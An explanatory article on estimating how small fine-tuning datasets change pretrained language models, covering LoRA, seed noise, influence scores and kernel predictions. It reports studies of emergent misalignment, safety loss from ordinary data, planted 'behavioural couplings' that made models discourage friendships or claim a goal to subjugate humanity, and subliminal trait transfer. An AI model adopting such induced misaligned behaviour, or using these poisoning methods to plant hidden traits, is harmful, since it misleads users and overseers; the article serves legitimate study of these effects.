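# Estimating how fine-tuning on a small dataset changes a pretrained model's behaviour

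## Pretraining, fine-tuning and how behaviour is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and it writes by picking one token after another. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous general collection of text. In fine-tuning, they or their customers train it further on a much smaller dataset with a narrower purpose, such as answering medical questions. A few thousand fine-tuning examples can change a model's replies even on subjects that the examples never touch, so people want to estimate how a small dataset has changed, or will change, a pretrained model. This is a case of data attribution, the general task of tracing a model's behaviour to examples in its training data.

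### Weights, loss and one step of training

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn input text into probabilities, mostly by multiplication and addition. Current models have billions of weights, which store whatever the models learn from their training data.

Training uses a score called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The training loss is the average over all included tokens. In fine-tuning, developers often include only the tokens of the answer, not those of the question.

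To lower the loss, the training software works out a slope for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone grew slightly. The full list of slopes is the gradient. One gradient step moves every weight a little way against its own slope:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. For example, a toy model might have a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 1 the loss is 4 and the slope is −4, so a step with learning rate 0.1 raises w to 1.4 and lowers the loss to 2.56. Further steps move w closer to 3, where the slope is zero and the weight stops changing. In a real model, each step updates billions of weights at once, using slopes averaged over a small batch of examples.

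### The large dataset and the small one

DeepSeek-AI pretrained a model of 1.6 trillion weights on 33 trillion tokens, according to its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Research on fine-tuning tends to use smaller models, ideally ones whose training history is public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two such models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Post-training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, uses far fewer tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family and 37.5 billion for SmolLM3, which was pretrained on 8 trillion.

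The fine-tuning datasets at issue here are smaller again. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They went through the data once, 16 examples at a time, which makes about 370 gradient steps. If an example runs to some 200 tokens, the whole set holds roughly one token for every five million in the model's pretraining. Their starting point had already received some assistant training, and "base model" therefore has a wide sense in what follows: the model as it stands just before the fine-tuning under study, whatever came earlier. (Developers often keep the term for a model fresh from pretraining.)

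Pretraining and fine-tuning differ as sharply in cost as in size. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors producing their 32-billion-weight reasoning model, including about 47 days on pretraining and its follow-up stages. They estimate the total cost at $2.75 million. That is too expensive to repeat just to find out how one document affected the model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is cheap enough to repeat a dozen or so times, and much of the evidence on small datasets comes from such repeated runs.

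### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning starts from the base weights and lets every one of them move. For a large model this takes a great deal of memory, and each fine-tuned version is as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which is now very common. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ of the base model frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

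W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. In GPT-3, the largest model Hu and colleagues used, a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 hold about 98,000 between them. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the model's matrices, so the saved file shrank by an even larger factor, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B starts as all zeros, so training begins exactly at the base model.

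This severe restriction mostly doesn't weaken what a small dataset can do. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning across ranks from 1 to 512. It reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets if the developer sets the learning rate about ten times higher. LoRA falls behind once the dataset outgrows the capacity of the added matrices. However, the supervised comparison is based on loss, and two models with equal loss on a dataset can still reply differently to questions outside it.

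### Checkpoints, seeds and the order of the data

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. Ettinger and colleagues released all the intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3, which is unusual. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson* that outsiders have only the final weights for the Llama and Qwen families. Someone who fine-tunes such a model can save checkpoints during fine-tuning but has none from pretraining.

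Two training runs on the same data with the same settings do not end at the same weights. Training software uses random numbers to shuffle the examples into batches and, with LoRA, to set the initial values of the matrix A. It may also switch off random parts of the network during training, a technique called dropout. A number called the seed fixes all these random choices. According to *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), even runs with the same seed can produce different weights, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time unless the software forces a fixed order.

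*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the initial weights and the data order each contribute to random variation in the final loss, although only in small pretraining runs. With five 300-million-weight models in each condition, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Either source alone produced nearly as much spread as both together, so holding one of them fixed reduces the spread only slightly. This makes it harder to measure the effect of an example by deleting it and training again. Unless the experimenter takes care, the deletion also moves later examples into different batches, and this reshuffling has an effect of its own.

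### Flat and steep curvature

Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. In a model with one weight, the loss near its minimum is shaped like a valley. Moving the weight a small distance d from the bottom raises the loss by about ½hd², where h is the curvature. A move of 0.5 therefore raises the loss by about 1.25 in a steep valley with h = 10, but by only about 0.0125 in a flat one with h = 0.1.

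If new data add a constant slope of 0.1 to the loss, the bottom of the valley shifts by that slope divided by the curvature, which is 0.01 in the steep valley and 1 in the flat one. The same data therefore move the weight a hundred times further where the old loss is flat.

With many weights, the valley has many directions, some steep and some flat. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026) describes a river valley, with steep walls across and a gentle fall along the stream. The Hessian is a table that records the curvature in every direction. It has a row and a column for every weight, and each entry records how the slope for one weight changes when another weight (or the same one) moves. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. In plain gradient descent, a learning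 rate above 2 divided by this eigenvalue makes each step overshoot the bottom and land higher up the opposite wall.

For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 billion billion entries, too many for any computer to store. Even its largest eigenvalue takes a lot of computation to find, and most studies that measured it directly used networks of around 10 million weights. Kalra and colleagues avoided this computation for a 7-billion-weight model by testing how far they could move the weights in the direction of a training step before the loss rose.

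### Turning a behaviour into a number

To show that fine-tuning changed a behaviour, we need a behaviour measure, a number we can compute from the model before and after fine-tuning. The simplest is the loss on one chosen answer. Suppose a test answer to a career question has three tokens, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The average loss is 0.84. If the fine-tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the average loss falls to 0.44, which means the answer has become much more likely. Computing this loss does not require sampling replies, and the loss varies smoothly with the weights, so it has a gradient. But it measures only one wording of the answer. A model may give a bad answer a lower loss than before and still almost never write it, or it may give the same bad advice in other words.

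A judged rate is closer to what a user would see. Paulo and colleagues asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, drew 10 replies to each, and had another language model grade every reply from 0 to 9 for how well it matched acceptable conduct. They counted replies graded below 3 as misaligned. After fine-tuning on the bad career advice, about 45% of replies scored below 3, while the base model's replies very rarely did. Most of the questions had nothing to do with careers. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from narrow data emergent misalignment.

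A rate like this varies with the sampled replies and with the training run. If 440 replies were independent draws, a true rate of 45% would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, not counting differences between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined both kinds of noise by measuring the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils. Repeated tests of the same model gave different scores, and the scores varied more after fine-tuning than before. In the most extreme case among their reruns, the same small Llama model, trained on the same data for the same number of passes, scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because of their cost. Paulo and colleagues did make one, with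 12 runs for each version of their dataset, using four starting points for the LoRA matrices and three data orders for each.

The judge is another weak point. Paulo and colleagues checked theirs against a second model and found a correlation of about 0.9, which suggests the judgements are consistent but is little evidence that a person would agree with them. A yes-or-no verdict also loses information. Fraser and colleagues show two replies to a request for hate speech, one essentially harmless and the other highly toxic, that their judge counted equally as fulfilling the request.

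### Whole dataset or single example, before training or after

Write f for a behaviour measure, θ₀ for the weights of the base model and θ(D) for the weights after fine-tuning on a dataset D. The effect of the whole dataset is then, to a first approximation,

f(θ(D)) − f(θ₀)

and the effect of one example z within it is

f(θ(D)) − f(θ(D without z)).

A dataset can have a large effect even when hardly any single example in it makes a detectable difference. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad career advice, and its rate of misaligned replies rose from almost zero to 45%. When they removed a random fifth of the examples, well over a thousand, the rate barely changed.

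After training, anyone with both the pretrained and fine-tuned models can measure the effect of the dataset by running the same test on each. The remaining difficulty is to choose the right test and account for variation between random seeds. Measuring the effect of a single example also requires fine-tuning the same base model again on the altered dataset. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) notes that this takes one rerun for every example. For 5,900 examples and 12 seeds each, that would be 70,800 fine-tuning runs.

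Neither difference can be measured before training, so a developer has to forecast from the base model, the proposed dataset and perhaps the result of a trial on a small part of that dataset. The forecast may concern the whole dataset, such as whether it will make the model worse at refusing dangerous requests, or its parts, such as which hundred examples to remove.

People estimate the effects of fine-tuning for several practical reasons. Some want to find the training examples that made a model start behaving oddly. Zhu and Cangelosi mention wrong labels in particular, which are common when data come from the web or from annotators without expertise. Others want to choose data well, or to know how much of it to collect. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) tries to predict how many examples a task needs, and checks the predictions on 30 tasks with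 between 50 and 5,000 examples each. A hospital or a law firm may worry that a model fine-tuned on its files has memorised private passages and will repeat them to strangers.

Fine-tuning can also have harmful side effects, which are hard to foresee because the data may look innocent. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on versions of two ordinary instruction datasets, each with 14,624 question-answer pairs and no safety-related questions. In every combination of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than the base model. Most of this increase disappeared when they kept the questions but trained the small Llama model on answers it had written itself. The content of the original answers, or perhaps only their format, therefore seems to have caused most of the harm, and a reader checking them for dangerous material would have had little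 reason to remove anything.

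## What counts as the effect of a fine-tuning dataset

### The whole dataset and a neutral control

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model gives the total effect of fine-tuning, including changes that almost any dataset would have caused. Training on a few thousand short answers on any subject may shorten the model's replies, and Fraser and colleagues found in their tests that even ordinary instruction data led to more unsafe replies. A researcher who sees a similar rise in unsafe replies after training on a suspicious dataset therefore can't yet attribute it to the dataset's content.

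A control run separates the effect of the content from the effect of fine-tuning as such. The researcher fine-tunes a second copy of the base model on a neutral dataset C and splits the total in two:

f(θ(D)) − f(θ₀) = [f(θ(D)) − f(θ(C))] + [f(θ(C)) − f(θ₀)]

Suppose the base model gives harmful replies to 2% of test questions. After fine-tuning on 5,000 bad answers, it gives harmful replies to 45%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000 sound answers instead, to 6%. The total effect of the bad answers is 43 percentage points. Fine-tuning on answers of this kind, whether sound or bad, accounts for 4 of those points, and the badness of the answers accounts for the other 39.

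The control should match the dataset in the number, length and format of its examples and in the training settings. A control with a tenth as many examples would take a tenth as many gradient steps and would usually leave the model closer to the base, so it would understate the general effect of fine-tuning. Even a tiny amount of irrelevant data has some effect. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) trained a model on single statements about invented things. When they instead used an unrelated sentence about hibernating frogs and toads, the loss on the invented statements still shifted slightly.

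No control dataset is fully neutral, so the choice of control determines what the comparison measures. If the fine-tuning dataset contains bad career advice, using good answers to the same questions as the control would isolate the effect of the advice being bad. With general conversation as the control, the difference would also include the effect of training on career topics. A developer deciding whether to release a model may need only the total change in behaviour, since users will encounter all of it, whatever its cause.

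### Removing an example and training again

The influence of an example or subset is the change in the model's behaviour when a researcher repeats the fine-tuning without it. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes changes to the dataset by multiplying each example's loss during training by its own multiplier. A multiplier of 1 leaves the example unchanged, and a multiplier of 0 cancels its contribution but keeps its place in the batch. The other examples then stay in the same batches and the same order, which avoids the reshuffling that ordinary deletion causes.

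Deleting half of the examples also halves the number of gradient steps if the number of passes through the data stays the same. The result then mixes the effect of losing those examples with the effect of training for less time. Researchers can avoid this by comparing subsets of equal size.

Researchers can observe many of these effects directly when the dataset is small. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, on 400 random halves of a dataset of 4,656 text chunks. They used 20 seeds for each half, for a total of 8,000 runs, and did another 8,000 with BERT, another small language model. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, divided a news classification dataset into eight groups and fine-tuned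 a model on all 256 combinations of them. With six LoRA ranks and three seeds, this took 4,608 runs. Their results include the effect of removing any combination of those eight groups. For a model with 7 billion weights, even a dozen runs for each version of the dataset, as in the work of Paulo and colleagues, is a large experiment.

An earlier approach was to fine-tune on one example alone. In 2024, Matelsky and colleagues trained Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion weights, on one short statement or a small set of them, starting from the original weights each time, and recorded how the loss on other statements changed. Each run took under a second. They built the statements from made-up words that were unlikely to have appeared in the pretraining data. Training on "a klarbu is a pimjon" and "all pimjons have a greev" should make "a klarbu has a greev" more likely, but the probabilities of this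 claim and its opposite barely changed. Phi-3 did much better when the same statements were in its prompt.

The experiment by Matelsky and colleagues supports a much narrower conclusion than the one they drew, which was that popular models cannot generalise or use logic in the way they appear to. They took one or a few very small gradient steps, with a learning rate of one millionth, on a model that is now old. A real fine-tuning dataset may express the same idea in hundreds of ways. They also measured the effect of each example on its own, which can differ greatly from its effect among thousands of others.

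### The average over seeds and one particular model

Because two runs on the same data produce different models, "the effect of this example" can mean two things. It can be the average effect over many possible training runs, or the effect on the one model that a developer actually trained. Ilyas and Engstrom show why the difference matters for prediction. Let f be the behaviour measure after a run on some altered dataset, f̂ a prediction of it, and E the average over seeds. The average squared error of the prediction then splits into two parts:

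E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

The first part is the reducible error, which is zero when the prediction equals the average result. The second is the irreducible error, which comes from the randomness of training and which no prediction can reduce. For example, suppose three equally likely seeds give harmful reply rates of 40%, 44% and 48%, and the prediction is 41%. The reducible error is (44 − 41)² = 9, and the irreducible error is (16 + 0 + 16)/3, or about 10.7. The total is about 19.7, so predicting the average exactly would remove less than half of the error.

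To study one particular model, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the data order, the starting weights and every other random choice. The irreducible error is then zero, so a method could in principle predict the result of each rerun exactly. If a method could do this for every seed, averaging its predictions would also give the average effect. But a correct average can be wrong for every individual model. A developer investigating a released model wants the effect on that model. Someone choosing data for the next run needs the average, because an effect that depends on one particular data order may not recur.

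The average effect of a dataset doesn't show whether it makes models vary more or less from one training run to the next. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and defines an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. The change can be measured in the mean, in the variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also picked out images of handwritten digits whose removal they predicted would make a small network's output less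 variable, and retraining confirmed it.

Variation between fine-tuning runs matters when the concern is rare outcomes. An average harmful reply rate of 5% might mean that every run gives about 5%, or that one run in twenty gives 100% and the rest give none. A change in the data that turned the first case into the second would have a mean influence of zero.

Random variation also explains much of the difficulty in predicting the effect of a single example. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared nine attribution methods, which score each training example by its estimated influence. On neural networks, all nine were about as good as chance at predicting the effect of removing one example, though six beat chance at predicting the results of training on random subsets. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this failure isn't necessarily the fault of the methods, because removing one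 example from a large dataset changes the distribution of results too little for a few reruns to reveal.

If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and removing an example changes the average by 0.5 points, a researcher needs 288 independent runs with the example and 288 without it to reduce the standard error of the estimated effect to 0.25 points, half the size of the effect. For a subset that changes the average by 10 points, two runs with it and two without give a standard error of 3 points, which is often good enough.

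### Why single effects don't add up

Suppose a base model answers a question about an obscure fact correctly 10% of the time. The fine-tuning dataset contains two copies of a sentence stating the fact, and either copy alone raises accuracy to 90%. If we remove one copy and fine-tune again, accuracy stays at 90%, so each copy has an influence of zero. But if we remove both, accuracy falls to 10%, so their joint effect is 80 percentage points even though their individual effects sum to zero.

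Adding up the single effects can also overstate the combined effect. Suppose the question needs two separate facts, and the model answers it correctly 90% of the time if it has learned both but only 10% of the time otherwise. Removing either fact lowers accuracy by 80 points, so the single effects add up to 160 points, but removing both facts also lowers accuracy by only 80.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide the credit among examples. It averages how much an example adds when the dataset is built one example at a time, over all possible orders. Whichever of the two duplicates comes first adds 80 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 40. With the two necessary facts, the first adds nothing and the second adds 80, so each again gets 40. The shares now add up to the joint effect, but they no longer distinguish a sentence we could delete without losing any of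 the effect from one whose deletion would remove all of it.

Most attribution methods produce one fixed score per example, and people predict the result of training on a subset S by adding up the scores:

predicted f(S) = b + sum of the scores of the examples in S

where b is a constant. This is a linear datamodel, a simple function that predicts behaviour from the choice of training data. As Heidari and colleagues point out, such a sum gives an example the same contribution whatever else is in the dataset, so no choice of scores can reproduce either of the cases above.

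How much this matters depends on the data. Heidari and colleagues designed a reasoning task with strong interactions, in which some of 24 groups of examples taught the same thing and others were useful only together. They trained small models from scratch on 1,024 combinations of these groups and used the results to predict the outcomes of other combinations. The normalised squared error was 0.67 for a linear datamodel and 0.07 for the best model that allowed for interactions. The gap was smaller when they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-weight model, on different sets of facts about sport and music. A linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in held-out results, and the best alternative, which combined several fitted models, explained 73%.

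Fine-tuning datasets are often redundant because their makers collect many examples of one behaviour. This is a likely reason why Paulo and colleagues saw so little change after removing a random fifth of the bad career advice. An influence near zero is therefore weak evidence that an example is harmless, since the model may learn the same thing from other examples.

### The linear datamodeling score

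To find out whether an attribution method works, researchers compare its predictions with actual reruns. Their standard test is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. For one behaviour measure, such as the loss on a test answer, it works as follows:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the fine-tuning dataset, all of the same size. *LoRIF* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each with half of the data.
2. Fine-tune the base model on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and record the average of the behaviour measure.
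3. For each subset, add up the scores that the attribution method gave to the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by the observed results and again by the predicted sums, and compute the correlation between the two rankings (the Spearman correlation).

Researchers usually repeat this for many test answers and report the average. A score of 1 means the method ranked every subset correctly, and a score near 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

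Suppose a dataset has four examples, A, B, C and D, and a method estimates how much each one changes the loss on a test answer: −0.40 for A, −0.20 for B, −0.10 for C and +0.05 for D. Suppose also that fine-tuning on each of the six two-example subsets gives the losses below, where rank 1 is the lowest loss.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Observed loss | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
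| A, B | −0.60 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 |
| A, C | −0.50 | 2 | 1.30 | 3 |
| A, D | −0.35 | 3 | 1.20 | 2 |
| B, C | −0.30 | 4 | 1.60 | 5 |
| B, D | −0.15 | 5 | 1.50 | 4 |
| C, D | −0.05 | 6 | 1.90 | 6 |

Four subsets are each off by one rank, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4. With n subsets and no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × (that sum) / (n³ − n). Here it is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89.

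Seed noise pulls the LDS towards zero, even for a perfect method. Vary and colleagues show that the measured correlation is roughly the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R), where R is the number of seeds per subset and λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. They found a median λ of 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch, but only 0.39 for fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0.19 for fine-tuned BERT. With one seed per subset, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.24 for the image classifier and 0.42 for GPT-2. Low scores from the two kinds of training are therefore not directly comparable. For example, in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) report a best LDS of only 0.21 on a large image dataset, which they attribute to both the limits of current methods and the randomness of retraining.

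Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and correct for it. In their tests, this reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer runs. When even that requires too much compute, *LoRIF* uses the tail-patch score, which is based on a little further training instead of reruns. This score tracked the LDS closely for all but one of the methods compared.

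### What a high score can hide

Since the LDS uses only ranks, it doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. If we multiplied every score in the example above by 1,000, the predictions would be absurd, but the LDS would still be 0.89. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of two established methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, to fit them on the same plot as their own method's, because they were so far from the right order of magnitude. A developer who wants to know whether removing 500 examples will cut harmful replies from 45% to 40% or to 5% needs the size of the effect as well as the order. An ordinary measure of error, such as the average squared difference between predicted and observed results, would detect errors in size.

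The LDS also evaluates only sums of scores. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups of data, in which training succeeds if the training data includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. All four groups have the same Shapley value, so every pair of groups has the same predicted sum, but four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The LDS can't be computed for these pairs because the predictions are all tied, even though each Shapley value is exactly right. In one of their retraining experiments with eight groups, a model that allowed for interactions reached a correlation of 0.74 when it predicted the result for each subset directly. When they reduced the same model to one score per group, the correlation fell to 0.39.

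Tests on random subsets of the data are a poor guide to what happens when someone chooses which examples to remove. People who use attribution scores usually want to remove the highest-scoring examples, which may all contain the same information. A random subset almost never leaves out all of such a group. If ten examples in a large dataset state the same fact, a random half of the data will exclude all ten only about once in a thousand draws, so a test with 100 subsets will probably never show how the model behaves when trained without that fact.

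Heidari and colleagues tested this kind of removal in their 24-group task by taking out every group that taught one necessary step. On ordinary unseen subsets, a model that allowed for interactions among up to three groups had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.67 for the linear datamodel. On the deliberate removals, its error was 6.3, compared with 2.7 for the linear datamodel. Accuracy on ordinary subsets therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on chosen ones. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) lists a separate test called brittleness, which removes the examples a method ranks highest and checks whether the model's prediction changes.

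A method can also predict the effect of small removals well and large ones less well, so an LDS is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the data was removed. Ilyas and Engstrom's method differentiates through the whole training run to find how the result responds to a slight change in each example's multiplier, then extends that slope in a straight line. Its LDS was close to 1 when they removed a random 1% of the data and lower when they removed 20%, because the true response curves away from the line.

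The most we can remove is the whole fine-tuning dataset, which leaves the base model. Adding up the influences of all the examples doesn't reliably estimate the effect of removing them together, as the two duplicate sentences show.

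## How pretraining shapes what a small dataset can change

### A model with one weight

A fine-tuning dataset can change a model a great deal, even though it may hold less than a millionth of the text the model has already trained on. A model with a single weight w illustrates why.

Suppose that each of a million pretraining examples has the loss ½w², which pulls the weight towards 0. The fine-tuning dataset has 100 examples. For 99 of them the loss is ½(w − 1)², which pulls towards 1, and for the last it is ½(w − 2)², which pulls towards 2. If a developer trained on everything together until the loss stopped falling, the weight would settle at the average of the 1,000,100 targets:

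w = (1,000,000 × 0 + 99 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 1,000,100 ≈ 0.0001

In fine-tuning, the weight starts at its pretrained value of 0, and only the 100 new examples pull on it. Their average target is 1.01, so the average slope is w − 1.01. Each full-batch step, which averages over all 100 examples, closes a tenth of the remaining distance if the learning rate is 0.1. After n steps,

w = 1.01 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

which gives 0.101 after one step and 0.658 after ten. The same 100 examples have moved the weight about 6,500 times further than in joint training.

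The number of pretraining examples doesn't appear in this formula, so a billion of them would lead to the same 0.658. A fine-tuning dataset of 10,000 examples in the same proportions would too, as long as the developer took ten full-batch steps. A dataset's effect therefore depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the targets, not on its share of all the data. More examples usually mean more steps, so size still matters indirectly. A single example's share of the data doesn't determine its effect either. Removing the one that pulls to 2 changes the result after ten steps from 0.658 to 0.651, but changes the joint result by only 0.000002.

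### Predicting changes from the base model's gradients

Pretraining supplies only a starting point in the one-weight model, but in a language model it also determines which outputs change together, because a fine-tuning step that improves one answer changes weights that other answers depend on.

We can work this out for small changes. Let f(x) be a number that the model computes for an input x, such as the log-odds of "yes" against "no" as the next token. Let g(x) be the gradient of f(x), not of the loss, at the base weights. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, then

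new f(x) ≈ old f(x) + g(x) · Δθ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Now take one gradient step on a training example z. If the loss on z rises at a rate c as f(z) rises, its slopes are c times g(z), and a step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηc g(z). Putting this into the first formula gives

change in f(x) ≈ −ηc K(x, z), where K(x, z) = g(x) · g(z)

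The function K is the neural tangent kernel. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient at the training example is (1, 1), c is −1 and η is 0.1. If the gradient at the test input is (2, 1), K is 3 and the step raises f(x) by 0.3. If a different pretraining run had made the gradient at the test input (1, −2), K would be −1 and the same step would lower f(x) by 0.1.

We can predict the result of fine-tuning without training the model by adding up the changes from each step, calculated with the base model's gradients. This works only if the output responds almost linearly to the weights and the gradients stay almost fixed throughout fine-tuning.

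*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested both conditions on RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in blanks in text. The tests covered 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, and five random datasets for each. On 12 of the tasks, a classifier built only from the base model's gradients consistently reached at least 90% of the performance of real fine-tuning. On one task, classifying film reviews by sentiment with 16 examples per label, it scored 88.3%, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. On classifying questions by type, it scored 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning.

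A good score shows that the gradients contain enough information for the task, but fine-tuning may still solve it in a different way. Malladi and colleagues therefore also checked the linear approximation and the stability of the gradients directly, and 8 of the 14 tasks passed. Their thresholds were generous. For example, the linear approximation passed if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

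The kernel account worked best when the task resembled pretraining. With a natural fill-in-the-blank prompt, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning was about 3 percentage points on tasks where the gap reached 16 points without such a prompt. The question-sorting task had only a colon as its prompt, which Malladi and colleagues suggest gave the model too little information. A high learning rate may also break the approximation, which they give as the likely reason one news task passed the classifier test but failed the direct checks.

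Later results on larger models are mixed. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) measured an average weight drift below 0.011 in every group of weights when fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, and presents this as support for the linear account. The paper predicts that the account will fail when the data come from a substantially new domain. Small drift is weak evidence by itself, since tiny changes can add up across billions of weights. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel changes when large language models are fine-tuned, although its directions stay remarkably stable. This would mean that fine-tuning mostly strengthens features the base model already has, and that the kernel is better at predicting which outputs change together than how much they change.

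In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning isn't always close to linear. To keep it close to linear, they add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the base weights. Their upper bound on that distance grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off with it. Their bound on the gap between the real model and its linear approximation keeps growing with training time even with the penalty, and its proof assumes a squared loss instead of the usual loss for language models. A strong penalty can also stop the model from learning the task well.

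These studies don't show how well the account predicts rates measured by judging whole replies, such as the share that are harmful. A reply depends on hundreds of token choices, so a small error in each probability can produce a large error in the predicted rate.

### The same fine-tuning data on two versions of a model

If pretraining determines which outputs change together, the same fine-tuning dataset should have different side effects on different base models. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a model on extra documents before the fine-tuning under study.

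Hahm and colleagues used next-token prediction to train the model on 1,000 documents describing an invented character with two unrelated behaviours, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the harmless behaviour, which for Ducky was explaining science like a rubber duck. As a control, they fine-tuned the original model on the same questions and answers.

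The control models learned the harmless behaviour and never showed the harmful one. The models trained on the documents showed the harmful behaviour in 23% to 93% of replies, across three invented characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. One model, fine-tuned only to express interest in quantum mechanics, began to state that its goal was to subjugate humanity. Before this fine-tuning, the document-trained models had rarely if ever shown either behaviour, so testing them for the harmful one would have found little or nothing. Hahm and colleagues call such a link between two behaviours a behavioural coupling.

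The effect depended on the behaviour used for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a similar but different behaviour, such as an interest in chemistry, the document-trained Qwen model showed the unwanted behaviour in at most 10% of replies, against 49% to 93% after the matching fine-tuning. Couplings could also form a chain. In another run, one set of documents paired rubber-duck science with discouraging friendships, and a second set paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates. Fine-tuning on rubber-duck science then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of replies, though no document described those two behaviours together.

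The documents made the link unusually plain. Those about Acaciawl, a character who loves owls and acacia trees, drew on a brief stating that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree, so the model may have learned the selectivity from the text as well. The reported spread covers only repeated sampling of replies to ten questions per behaviour, not repeated training runs. It is unknown whether couplings this strong form from scattered mentions in trillions of tokens. But the comparison with the control is clean, and it shows that any method for forecasting side effects needs some information about the base model as well as the fine-tuning dataset.

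On the kernel account, the documents may have made the gradients for the two behaviours overlap, so that training on one also changed the other. Hahm and colleagues did not measure gradients, and their own starting hypothesis was that fine-tuning selects a persona the model has already learned.

### Subliminal learning

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no visible connection to the data, and whether it does can depend on the base model. Cloud and colleagues described an example in 2025, called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of cats, writes sequences of numbers. Researchers remove everything except the numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on them, and the student starts naming cats as its favourite animal. This largely failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

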